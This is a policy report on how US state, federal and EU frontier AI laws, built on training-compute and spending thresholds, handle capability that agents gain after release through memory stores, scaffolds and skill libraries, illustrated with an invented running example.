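# Frontier AI laws and capability stored outside the model: memory, tools and skill libraries

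## Model weights, memory, tools and skills: what the terms mean

Frontier AI laws place safety and reporting duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, and a similar bill is before the US Congress. Whether these laws cover a model depends mainly on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

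A model's training compute stops growing when training ends, but companies can attach memory, tools and libraries of reusable programs to a finished model. These additions can make the product more capable for months after release while the model itself stays the same. Lawmakers can therefore target the trained model, the company that developed it, the working system around it, or the service that the public buys.

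### Weights, training and FLOP

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. To produce a reply, a program chooses one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

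Training sets the weights. They start out random. The developer's computers run a stretch of text through the model, compare the predicted next token with the real one, and work out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. Every weight then moves a small step in the better direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the error, ∇L for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Developers repeat the step over trillions of tokens. Afterwards they train the model further on sample conversations and on tasks with checkable answers, which also adjusts the weights.

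One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. By a common rule of thumb, running a token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and working out the corrections to the weights takes about 4 more, so total training compute is roughly 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens). A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion training tokens comes to about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model under US state laws. Designs that use only part of their weights for each token need fewer operations.

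### Why a released model normally stays frozen

At release, the developer copies the finished weights onto many machines and stops adjusting them. An improved version is a new set of weights, usually with a new name or number.

Cost is one reason, because a machine runs efficiently when it handles many users' requests at once on the same weights. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, an essay from a technology podcast, gives a rough estimate that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous sequences to run efficiently. An individual with a private, constantly updated copy might need over 100 times the compute for the same work. Large organisations, unlike most people, could fill a batch that size with their own traffic.

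Changing a model's weights also complicates safety testing, because an evaluation describes the weights that were tested. Nearly all current techniques for making models behave well assume fixed weights, according to the same essay. If a model learned from its users every day, a malicious user could try to plant a hidden behaviour in it. Further training on narrow material can also damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

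### How a system improves while the weights stay fixed

A frozen model keeps nothing from one request to the next. For every request, software around the model assembles a text called the context, and the model's output depends on the weights and that text, apart from some randomness in picking tokens:

output = f(θ, c)

After release, the model's weights θ are constant. The context c is new each time, and a better context gives a better answer. Anything outside the weights can help only by adding useful text to c or by running as a program whose results are added to c.

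The software that manages all this is called the scaffold. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, calls it the harness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" for the part that runs the agent's loop and "scaffold" for the part that adds tools and memory. Most writers do not make this distinction, and from here on this report uses "scaffold" for both. In the loop, as Reid and colleagues describe it, the system plans how to make progress, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. They reserve the word "agent" for systems with such a loop. In practice, the model writes the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The scaffold then runs the tool, such as a web search or a file editor, and adds the result to the context for the next round.

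Memory works by writing, indexing, searching and inserting. Suppose a coding agent has spent half an hour finding out where a project loads its data. At the end of the session the scaffold sends the transcript back to the model with an instruction to pick out facts worth keeping, and saves the reply as a line of text: the data loader is in the file utils/loader.py. A smaller model then converts that line into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Weeks later someone asks the agent to speed up data loading. The scaffold converts the request into a vector q and scores every stored vector d by the cosine of the angle between them:

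sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The highest-scoring entries go into the context as ordinary text, above the user's request, so the model starts the task with the file name and skips the half-hour search.

Designs differ in each of these steps. Gu compares three agents. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, searches its conversation history by vector. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of project notes at the start and searches the live files by name and pattern. CheetahClaws, which Gu built, stores a confidence value and a date with each entry and uses both in ranking. The date matters because memories go stale. If a programmer moves the data loader, the saved line becomes false but still ranks at the top. Gu proposes treating each retrieved entry as a hypothesis and checking it against the current files. Without this check, a larger store can make an agent worse.

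A skill library stores procedures. An agent first works on a task by trial and error until a check, such as a test, confirms the result. The scaffold then has the model turn the successful steps into a general program, replacing specific file names or addresses with inputs, and write a short description of what the program does. Both go into the library. On later tasks, the context contains only a list of descriptions, and the scaffold loads the full entry when the model picks one. Gu cites Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, as an early system with such a library.

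An agent that finds a working solution in one attempt out of twenty needs to find it only once if it saves the program. From then on, it succeeds about as often as it picks the right program and fills in the inputs correctly, because an ordinary processor runs the code. Later programs can also call earlier ones, so a long procedure may need only a few lines of new code. According to Gu, the typical failures are choosing the wrong skill and accepting a plausible result that nothing has checked.

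The scaffold can change too. Many agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. An agent with permission to edit that file can add a rule after a failure, such as running the tests before reporting that a bug is fixed, and start the next session with that rule in place. Some developers also let an agent rewrite the scaffold's code, including the tool descriptions, the order of steps and the number of retries. A test suite scores the old and new versions, and the better one stays. Gu points out that the field has no standard for which of these parts may change on their own and which should wait for review.

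Gu expresses performance over a long task as P = Φ(R, M, C, S, O, G), where R is the model's reasoning, M is memory, C is context construction, S is skill selection, O is orchestration of the steps, and G is governance, meaning checks and permissions. Larger training runs mainly improve R, while the other five can improve without any change to the weights. Gu uses the expression to classify the parts, gives no formula for Φ, and concedes that reasoning and context are hard to separate, since a stronger model can make up for a messier context. Reid and colleagues caution that a scaffold is necessary for a competent agent but not sufficient, because much of the skill at planning and using tools comes from training. How much external stores add to what the weights can already do has to be measured. The effect can be substantial. For example, the SWE-agent project got higher coding scores from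 the same model by redesigning its interface.

### Fine-tuning and continual learning change the weights

In fine-tuning, a developer trains finished weights further on a smaller, more specific set of material, such as medical records or a company's own code. This changes θ, so the new ability is present even when the context is empty.

Low-rank adapters, a common shortcut for changing a model's weights, blur the line a little because they leave the original weight file unchanged and store a small correction beside it. If one block of weights is a table W with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16 replaces W in the calculation with W + AB, where A and B together hold only 320,000 numbers. Because the model then computes with different weights, adapters belong with the weights, unlike memory entries, which are text that the model reads.

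Continual learning would make such updates routine, with the weights changing day by day as the model works. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* predicts this and argues that written notes cannot replace it. It describes a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries to play, writes notes for the next student and leaves. However long the line, the last student will not play well on the first attempt, because each student's brain has to learn the skill through practice. The analogy is persuasive for abilities that are hard to put into words. It fits skill libraries less well, since a model can run a saved program without having learned the skill itself.

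The same essay observes that many proposed AI rules assume a sequence of training, testing and then deployment, and that daily weight updates would leave no distinct moment between the end of training and release. It suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. The essay is about changing weights, but a growing store creates the same difficulty today. A developer can also use the records in a store to train the next model, and so move an ability from the store into the weights.

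### The running example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, tests it and releases it inside an agent product. The testing includes a fixed set of hazardous-capability tests, which indicate whether a system could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a protected network. On release day, the product's skill library is empty and the system passes 10% of these tests.

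The agent works for customers for six months, and the scaffold saves its successful procedures until the library holds 3,000 entries. On the same tests, with the library attached, the system now passes 45%. The weights are unchanged, with the same checksum on both dates, and there is no adapter.

Building the library takes little compute. If the model has one trillion weights and each entry took a million tokens to develop and write, then at 2 FLOP per weight per token the whole library took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the 10^26 threshold. The added ability is also portable. The score falls back to 10% when the library is detached, and another installation of the same model reaches 45% when given a copy. The entries can each look harmless, since routines for scanning a network or reading error logs have everyday uses and become hazardous only in combination. The developer learns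 that the score has risen only if somebody reruns the tests.

### Four things a law can regulate

In this example the model is the same in month six as on release day, so a law that ties duties to the model and renews them when the model changes would not obviously apply again. The developer is the company that trained the model. A law can require it to assess and report risks across its whole business, including risks that arise after release. The AI system, or agent, is the model together with its scaffold, tools and stores. It has changed a great deal by month six, and the company that runs it may never have trained a model. The service is what the provider offers to the public. It changes along with the system, but a law on public services would not cover an identical system that a company keeps for its own staff.

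Existing and proposed laws mix these targets. The main instruments stood as follows in early December 2026:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027; the governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts.
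- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, The Paypers reports.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is still a bill; LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows its introduction and referral to House committees on 23 July 2026.
- The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.
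- China's Interim Measures for generative AI services have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China.

New York is preparing to enforce its law. It has opened a registration portal for large developers and announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, the date given in Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The state counts compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications as well as the original training run, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The federal bill similarly counts compute from the original run and any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

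The federal bill may still change. On 19 November, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of its two lead sponsors, published an outline under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full wording was not yet public (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

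## The case for regulating the trained model

Supporters of model-based rules want the law to identify the most capable models by a measure regulators can check before release, and to place duties on the companies that train them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU already do this, using training compute as the measure. The model is a convenient place to start because thousands of products can run on the same one, and the company that trained it understands it better than the businesses and individuals who use it. By regulating a few developers, the government can mostly leave everyone else alone.

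### Why training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) was the first paper to set out this view in full. Heim and Koessler wrote it before any developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so parts of it are out of date, but its reasoning still fits the laws in force.

Training compute gives a rough idea of a model's capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and prediction error, and models with lower error usually do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage when misused, and more people come to rely on them. Each of these relationships is approximate, so Heim and Koessler call compute only "a very crude proxy" for risk.

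The compute threshold's other advantages are mostly administrative. An Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy some 10,000 of these chips for a year at full speed. Developers plan runs of that size closely and can estimate the total before they begin, which lets a regulator ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the weights. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately lower a benchmark score while giving up much less capability.

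Training with more compute also costs more, so the rule spares small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, and for one of 10^25 operations about $7 million, assuming $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments.

Heim and Koessler proposed compute as an initial filter, not as the basis for deciding which safeguards a developer needs. A developer above the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine the safeguards. The developer could drop any early precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes thresholds as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

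### How 10^26 became the American line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. Companies developing a model trained with more operations than that had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were placeholders, because Biden instructed the Commerce Secretary to define the criteria and update them regularly.

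The EU set the threshold in its AI Act at 10^25 operations, low enough to cover several models already on the market. A model above that threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though its provider can try to prove otherwise. According to Heim and Koessler, the American threshold differs because the American order aimed at models beyond the frontier of the day, whose abilities nobody had yet seen, while the EU also wanted to cover models at the frontier.

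President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The three state laws use the order's figure of 10^26, and so does a House draft called the Great American AI Act, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. She finds no strong technical basis for the figure. The first model to pass it was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

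Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, by the end of 2028. Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU threshold not long after Google released its video model Veo 2.

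These forecasts count models, and one company can train many, so they do not show that hundreds of firms will face the rules. Falling prices do suggest that more firms will, however. Heim and Koessler report that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $10 million in 2030. California already reserves its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and this threshold gives small firms there much of their protection.

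Raising the threshold would shorten the list but let through more capable models, because better training methods get more capability from the same compute each year. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, to keep up with capability, and also a reason to raise it, to avoid burdening smaller developers.

### The answer on tools, memory and skills

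Heim and Koessler discuss "post-training enhancements" but not skill libraries. These enhancements include fine-tuning, prompting methods and the other work that turns a pretrained model into a product such as ChatGPT. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would.

Even so, they would count only the compute of the main training run. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much, so including it would barely change the total. Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring every version would bring many more firms under the rules. But New York has since chosen to count compute from later fine-tuning.

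They would account for enhancements when setting thresholds and testing models. Regulators would base the threshold on what finished products can do, and could leave a safety margin of about an order of magnitude for future improvements. Developers would apply the enhancements during testing to draw out as much of the model's ability as they can, and would repeat the tests periodically and for each new model family. Minor variations would not need new tests.

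This view also assumes that enhancements added after training have limited effect. Heim and Koessler expected pretraining to remain critical and thought enhancements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Some enhancements also work better on larger models. If Heim and Koessler are right, a developer above the threshold is the right company to regulate, whatever its customers attach later, and a model far below the threshold will stay fairly weak.

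The paper's own figures include a twentyfold gain, which is 1.3 orders of magnitude and already exceeds the safety margin. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when the paper was written, so gains of 5 to 20 times could let a well-equipped model match one trained roughly one to two years later.

The limit is also more plausible for some stores than for others. In the running example, a much weaker model would probably do worse with the same library, because it would misread some entries and choose badly among others. But a saved program works equally well whichever model calls it, so the model's own ability matters less when programs handle more of the task.

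The compute for testing a model with a store attached is cheap. At Heim and Koessler's price for training, the compute behind the invented library would cost around $4,000, or about $42,000 if running the agent cost ten times as much per operation. A developer could therefore have its agent build a trial library by practising on hazardous tasks before release, then test the two together. Customers' work would produce a different library, so the developer would still have to test again later. The exemption for minor variations complicates that later testing, because a library reaches 3,000 entries through small additions, each of which might count as minor.

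### Objections from models that change

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, was the main early critic of compute thresholds. She wrote in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports. One of her reasons was that some techniques improve a model's answers without further training, such as generating many answers and keeping the best, or retrieving documents into the context. Her objection applies directly to memory stores, which work by retrieval.

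Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked what thresholds are for. A crude measure can be good enough to decide who must notify the government and run tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. A registration rule that catches the wrong company causes only some extra paperwork. This is a good answer for models that the law covers unnecessarily, but it doesn't address models below the threshold that become dangerous through their tools, because their developers don't have to file anything.

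In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) estimated how capable such a model might become. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in the compute spent on answering improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual compute per task could then perform like one trained with about 10^27. He noted that many methods stopped improving well before that point, but that developers were quickly pushing the limit back. The deeper difficulty, he argued, is that a training threshold is meant to separate models that could be dangerous from those that could not, so it regulates "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". Once ability depends on what happens during use, the regulator has to know how people are using the model. Ord was writing about compute, but the same argument applies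 to stores.

Caputo makes a related complaint about the EU law's wording. The law covers "models", which was reasonable when it was drafted, but AI systems and agents may now be the greater source of risk. He wrote in early 2025, when reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were giving disappointing results, and he acknowledged that existing laws would keep working if developers found a way to continue scaling. He also credited compute thresholds with showing regulators where risk came from and placing the burden on large companies instead of users. To keep those benefits, he suggested more transparency, finding other scarce inputs to regulate, and better-staffed regulators that could monitor similar models as a group. He warned that a government could abuse the power to watch and control in detail how people use AI. Supporters of model-based rules see this risk as a reason to keep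 regulating the model despite the approach's faults.

Wilf-Townsend (2025) took the objection furthest in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*. He argued that many AI rules treat the model as a finished product with fixed abilities. If use changes the model, training compute becomes a worse guide to what it can do, and there may eventually be as many different models as users. He thought this could end model-based regulation.

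Audits would become less useful too. A developer could test a model and find that it does not help with making a bioweapon, but a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might then use it in ways that slowly and unintentionally add to its abilities. Users could also wear down the safeguards that the original assessment relied on.

Responsibility becomes harder to assign as well. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes care to prevent racial discrimination, a software company that retrains the model for insurance work, and an insurance agent whose daily use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but could not have foreseen it, while the developer, which had the expertise, no longer controlled the model. Rules aimed at the developer's conduct would have the same problem, since important changes would happen after the developer had done its part. He suggests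 that lawmakers may want continuous monitoring, or limits on how developers allow models to change, but notes that monitoring individual users' models would raise privacy concerns.

Wilf-Townsend called all this speculative and acknowledged that continual learning might be little more than better memory. But in the running example, better memory is enough to make the release-day tests outdated.

A store of memories or skills outside the model is still easier to supervise than weights that keep changing. An inspector can read the entries, delete a dangerous one and rerun the tests on a copy, but nobody can read weights that way. However, thousands of customers may each have a private library, which the developer may have no right to inspect.

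### Defining the frontier by capability

Some critics would still regulate the model but change how the law identifies it. Maldonado's main complaint about using compute is that two models with identical abilities can fall under different rules. One developer may pay for a huge training run while another gets similar results for far less by training a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks these laws address, such as mass casualties, and to create a process for updating it. She points to the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones available.

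Maldonado's proposal aims to make the definition follow dangerous abilities and to keep the category small, but these aims can conflict. If the test were a fixed level of danger, more models would meet it each year as those abilities spread. A model could drop out of the category while remaining as dangerous as when it entered if the test were closeness to the frontier.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler rejected capability tests as the first filter. They argued that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, that small changes in a prompt can change the result, and that developers can choose favourable tests. They also noted that no one can test a model before it exists, and thought that regulators lacked the expertise. These objections mattered more then, when the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities was only about a year old.

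The US government has since adopted a capability test for cyber risk. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

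Outsiders cannot judge how the test works. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the voluntary framework had met its deadline but that officials would not disclose its contents. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a public compute or capability screen alongside the secret tests, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. Export controls have long used published limits, such as those on encryption key length.

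### Would testers attach the store?

The order refers to "AI models" throughout this section and does not mention tools, memory or scaffolds. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the same process as deciding whether an "AI system" qualifies, but this may be loose wording in a summary. The testers probably attach some tools, because a model that can only write text cannot break into a network. But they could use their own standard scaffold and never test the product that customers use.

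Suppose the NSA set its threshold at 30% on the hazardous-capability tests in the running example. The bare model would never reach it, and the complete product wouldn't reach it on release day. The product would pass 30% only if someone tested it with its library months later. Testing only before release would miss this change even with everything attached, and the order's framework is for models under development. A trial library built for the test would help if the testers asked for one.

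The government may also overlook systems built on older or cheaper models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top products of US developers. A cheaper model with a large skill library could be better at hacking than a newer one straight out of training, yet fall outside the review.

Maldonado's proposal leaves the same question open. She wants frontier laws to stay focused on models with exceptional capabilities, and other laws to deal with harms such as discrimination or surveillance that come from how people use AI systems. The added ability in the running example does not fit neatly into either category, because it is a cyber capability of the kind frontier laws were written for, but it comes from months of use.

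## The case for regulating the developer

In the running example, the skill library sits on a company's servers and grows through a product the company sells. A law could put duties on that company regardless of whether the model has changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They want frontier rules to apply to the large businesses that build the most powerful AI, of which they count five to ten in the United States. The rules would cover all the serious risks those businesses create, including those that have little to do with any one model.

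### Ability that comes from outside the model

A powerful AI system now often combines several models with other software. Its abilities and risks therefore depend partly on that software and on the computing power the company uses to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main evidence is o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

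They also describe cases in which a regulator who assessed models one at a time would miss the danger. A company might run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task. Or it might own a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge. Each is fairly safe alone, and the risk comes from using them together. A skill library could replace the weaker model, supplying the knowledge while the agent does the planning.

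The paper's evidence is better for reasoning time than for scaffolds, where Ball and Ramakrishnan cite earlier research and measure nothing themselves. They also concede that the most powerful models will probably pass any fixed compute threshold within a few years, so the threshold would not miss those models for long. They object that by then it would cover too many other models.

They also doubt that regulators can keep measuring training compute consistently. Regulators would have to decide whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data or used for a run that failed and had to restart, and whether all the compute that runs a released model counts as training compute if the model keeps learning. Two states with the same threshold could decide differently and disagree about which models it covers.

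### A spending trigger and regular reports

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work to develop or train general-purpose models would count. Lawmakers could pick another sum or count only spending on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan reason that a company's budget changes more slowly than its technology, and that legislators without technical training can understand a spending threshold. A high threshold would also exempt startups.

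Under this wording, spending on scaffolds would not clearly count towards the $1 billion, even though scaffolds are one reason for giving up the compute threshold. That hardly matters for a company already spending well over $1 billion, because the duties would apply to its whole business.

Ball and Ramakrishnan do not recommend specific duties for developers, and say they might disagree with each other about which to choose. The lightest rules would make developers disclose how they train and test models and how they use them internally. The heaviest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. A law between these extremes could require written risk procedures, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

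The disclosure duty shows how a rule about the company could cover a skill library. A model-based law typically requires a report when a developer releases a new model, so someone has to define "new". A strict definition would require a report for every small adjustment to the weights or scaffold, and a looser one could easily miss important changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the developer report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had run. Between these reports, it would also disclose major decisions likely to raise capability or risk substantially.

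A library that the company maintains is part of a system it deploys, so the regular report would cover it. The extra report probably wouldn't, because nobody in the running example decides to raise the score from 10% to 45%. The only large decision was to switch the library on, when it was empty. But a company that never looks can truthfully say in its regular report that it found nothing. Listing its tests would at least show that it had run none with the library attached.

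Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Once a drug leaves the factory, nothing the manufacturer does normally makes it riskier. American law therefore regulates banks largely as companies and drugs product by product. A frozen model with no external stores is more like the drug, but a model whose library grows every day on the provider's servers is more like the bank.

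### How far American law already does this

Current state laws combine regulation of the model with regulation of the company. They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and many of the duties concern how the company is run. California reserves its heaviest duties for companies above a revenue threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as CounselStack reproduces it, includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the developer's responsibility continues after release. A Utah bill, HB 286, used the same 10^26 threshold and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. It died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of hybrid could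 be a sensible step towards a trigger based entirely on the company.

The federal FRONTIER Act would add a spending test. The Tech Times article *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill's June draft set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill text on Rep. Trahan's website has three tiers. Its dollar tests cover the preceding 36 months, include the company's affiliates, and apply again on the first day of every month.

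| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI-related development expenditure | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |
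| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such expenditure | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The $1 billion spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, a third of the Carnegie figure. The revenue threshold for the same tier is so low that spending will usually decide whether a laboratory falls into it. A laboratory that spent $3 billion over three years and earned $100 million would escape California's strictest rules but fall into the federal bill's middle tier. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends the link to research investment as a way to spare smaller innovators in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office.

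The Commerce Department official who would run the scheme could raise these thresholds, but only Congress could lower them, even if dangerous systems became much cheaper to build.

Counting affiliates makes it harder for a developer to avoid the law by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through such arrangements, as they already do in banking and labour law. But the bill may need rewording, because it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, could exclude a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. Affiliates also count towards the bill's dollar tests without clearly taking on the duties, so a sister company that ran the agent and kept its library might not need its own safety framework.

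### Does spending on stores and scaffolds count?

The bill counts amounts "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". Paying engineers to write a scaffold or a memory system fits naturally under "development". The bill takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal statute, which describes a machine-based system and does not mention weights. "Training" and "fine-tuning" refer to weights, and a company could argue that the whole list concerns models. But "security" and "evaluation" include work that doesn't change the weights, so the broader reading is stronger.

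The cost of filling the library is harder to classify. If the developer has its agent practise on trial tasks to build up skills, the cost looks like development. But in the running example, the entries come from paid work for customers. That compute is an operating cost of the service, and the bill's list doesn't include deployment or running a model. A company could reasonably leave that cost out, even though the compute produced the whole gain in capability.

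Ball has also drafted a statute with a narrower test. It counts spending that standard accounting rules recognise and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development. Spending on a team that worked mostly on ordinary product features and partly on the scaffold might not count under that test, but the bill would let a regulator count the relevant share.

The answer could decide whether a medium-sized company enters the middle tier. Three hundred scaffold engineers at $500,000 each a year cost $450 million over three years, almost half of the $1 billion threshold. The compute for the invented library costs a few thousand dollars, too little to affect the total.

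### The running example

Suppose the developer has spent $2 billion and earned $300 million in three years. It is in the middle tier and must have a safety framework that applies to each of its frontier models. An annual audit checks whether the company followed that framework. If the framework requires new tests only when the weights change, the company can pass the audit while its product scores 45%. The quarterly summaries cover internal use, so they would not cover the library unless the company's own staff also used the agent. A rule about stores would fit best in the minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Commerce Department would have to issue within 180 days of enactment.

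The result is better if the developer is in the top tier. Its verifier judges whether the safeguards are adequate as well as whether the company follows them, and Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, says the verifier can see the developer's full operations and company records. The verifier must report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding from new information that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Commerce official can also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification to the developer's "model, system, or operations", and "system" is broad enough to include a skill library.

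All this depends on whether the verifier tests the product with its library attached.

### Companies that trained no model

A company can buy access to somebody else's model, build a scaffold and a large skill library around it, and sell the result. It would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act however much it spent, because every tier requires having trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Carnegie wording has the same limit, since it counts only spending on developing or training models.

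Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the related problem of dangerous abilities spreading to models well behind the frontier. They believe rules on companies would still be needed for the leading developers, whose systems will pose risks of their own, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Strict limits on who may possess or use capable models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They prefer heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

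Lawmakers could widen the trigger to cover spending on AI systems, which would bring in the largest companies that build on other firms' models. It would miss small companies, though, because a dangerous library can be cheap. Supporters of company rules can reply that when a small company uses a model over the internet, every request passes through the model developer's servers, and the developer could have a duty to watch for dangerous use there. That would not work for models whose weights anyone can download.

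### Learning after release

The other main objection is that rules for developers concentrate on what happens before release, while a store fills up afterwards. Wilf-Townsend's argument about models that keep learning applies here too. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating AI development, which it defined as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On that definition, the library's six months of growth would fall outside development. The clause limited only state power, and states could still have made rules for the period after release.

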